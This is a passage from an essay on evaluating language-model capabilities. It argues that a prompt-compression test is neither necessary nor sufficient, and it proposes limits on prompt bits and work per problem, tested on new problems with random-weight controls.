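The compression test handles six of the seven cases correctly, from recitation to real skill. The log-ratio and the prompt value distinguish a decisive hint from a useless prompt, but they measure the prompt's effect, so a value of zero can mean either that the model needed no help or that the help didn't work. EDL has the same ambiguity unless the evaluator also looks at the final loss. It also requires a whole set of examples.

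### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A model can therefore produce an answer from a prompt that supplies only a few bits of it without having any capability beyond producing that particular text. In the quotation, trigger and key examples, the prompt supplies few bits, but the model's success doesn't show that it could solve a second problem.

A model can also have a capability without passing this test. Suppose a prompt contains the grammar and vocabulary of an invented language in 20,000 bits, and the model then translates a sentence whose translation takes 60 bits. The model fails because the prompt is far longer than the answer, yet the translation shows that it can learn a language from a description. With 1,000 such sentences, the answers would total 60,000 bits and the model would pass with the same prompt, although nothing about the model has changed. Some skills may have no short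 prompt that elicits them, like the hidden code-writing skill that only fine-tuning brought out.

The definition works better for a task than for a single answer. A repaired version might limit the prompt to b bits and the work to w per problem. A model would have the capability at those limits if some prompt, fixed before the problems are drawn, makes it reach a required score on new problems while staying within both. This combines the definitions of Vergara-Browne and colleagues and of Sunehag, and each part excludes some of the hard cases.

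Testing on new problems rules out the stored quotation, the triggered proof and the encrypted answer, as well as hints written for individual problems. Hints for 90 problems, at 60 bits each, would take 5,400 bits and probably do little for the 91st. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe a 3,992-bit program that does help with new problems. It raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard 100-point score for translating new sentences from English to French. If the program was one of their prompting methods, 3,704 of those bits were the script that runs the model, which leaves fewer than 300 for the prompt.

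A control is needed to show that the model contributed more than the ability to follow a program or fit some data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also applied their methods to Olmo 3 7B with random weights. The best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained weights, so the methods alone can't explain the result. For the cellular rule, a better control would be an ordinary interpreter that receives the same program. If the interpreter does equally well, the prompt supplied the method, although the model can still do the task.

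The work limit excludes the transformer that proves theorems by trying every text. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2024) has a similar problem with its definition of when a model can solve a task from examples. It acknowledges that an infinitely deep and wide transformer with random weights might count as capable of most problems, though the transformer might need more examples than its context can hold. A work limit also has to cover repeated attempts. In one of Sunehag's examples, a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds in 40% needs only 5.

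The two limits must still be chosen, and a generous one can hide real differences. Sunehag observes that stored knowledge may save work when the input must be short but save nothing when the input can supply the same help. For example, a chess engine with a book of openings has no advantage over one without it if the prompt can name the best move. Reporting the score for a range of limits is therefore more informative than declaring that a model has or lacks a capability.

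### The defender's modest reading

A defender may reply that the definition was meant only to exclude prompts that contain the answer, not as a complete theory of ability. It does this well for long answers with little regularity. A 60-bit prompt cannot contain a 900-bit proof unless the model already links the two, and comparing their lengths is much easier than running a control.

Length is unreliable even for this purpose. In the problem about the birds, the answer is just 1300, so the rule excludes any useful explanation as too long. A short prompt can specify all of a very regular answer, such as a million ones. The hint about logarithms is a tenth of the solution's length but supplies most of the difficult part of the solution.

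A more direct test of whether a prompt contains the answer is to keep the prompt and change the question. Yu and colleagues prove that when a prompt is long enough compared with the answer, a transformer that gives the answer to one question will give it with almost the same probability to any other question of the same length that ends in the same token. If the model still answers 1300 after someone changes the number of birds, the prompt supplied that answer. If the answer changes correctly with the question, the model is doing at least the last part of the computation itself.
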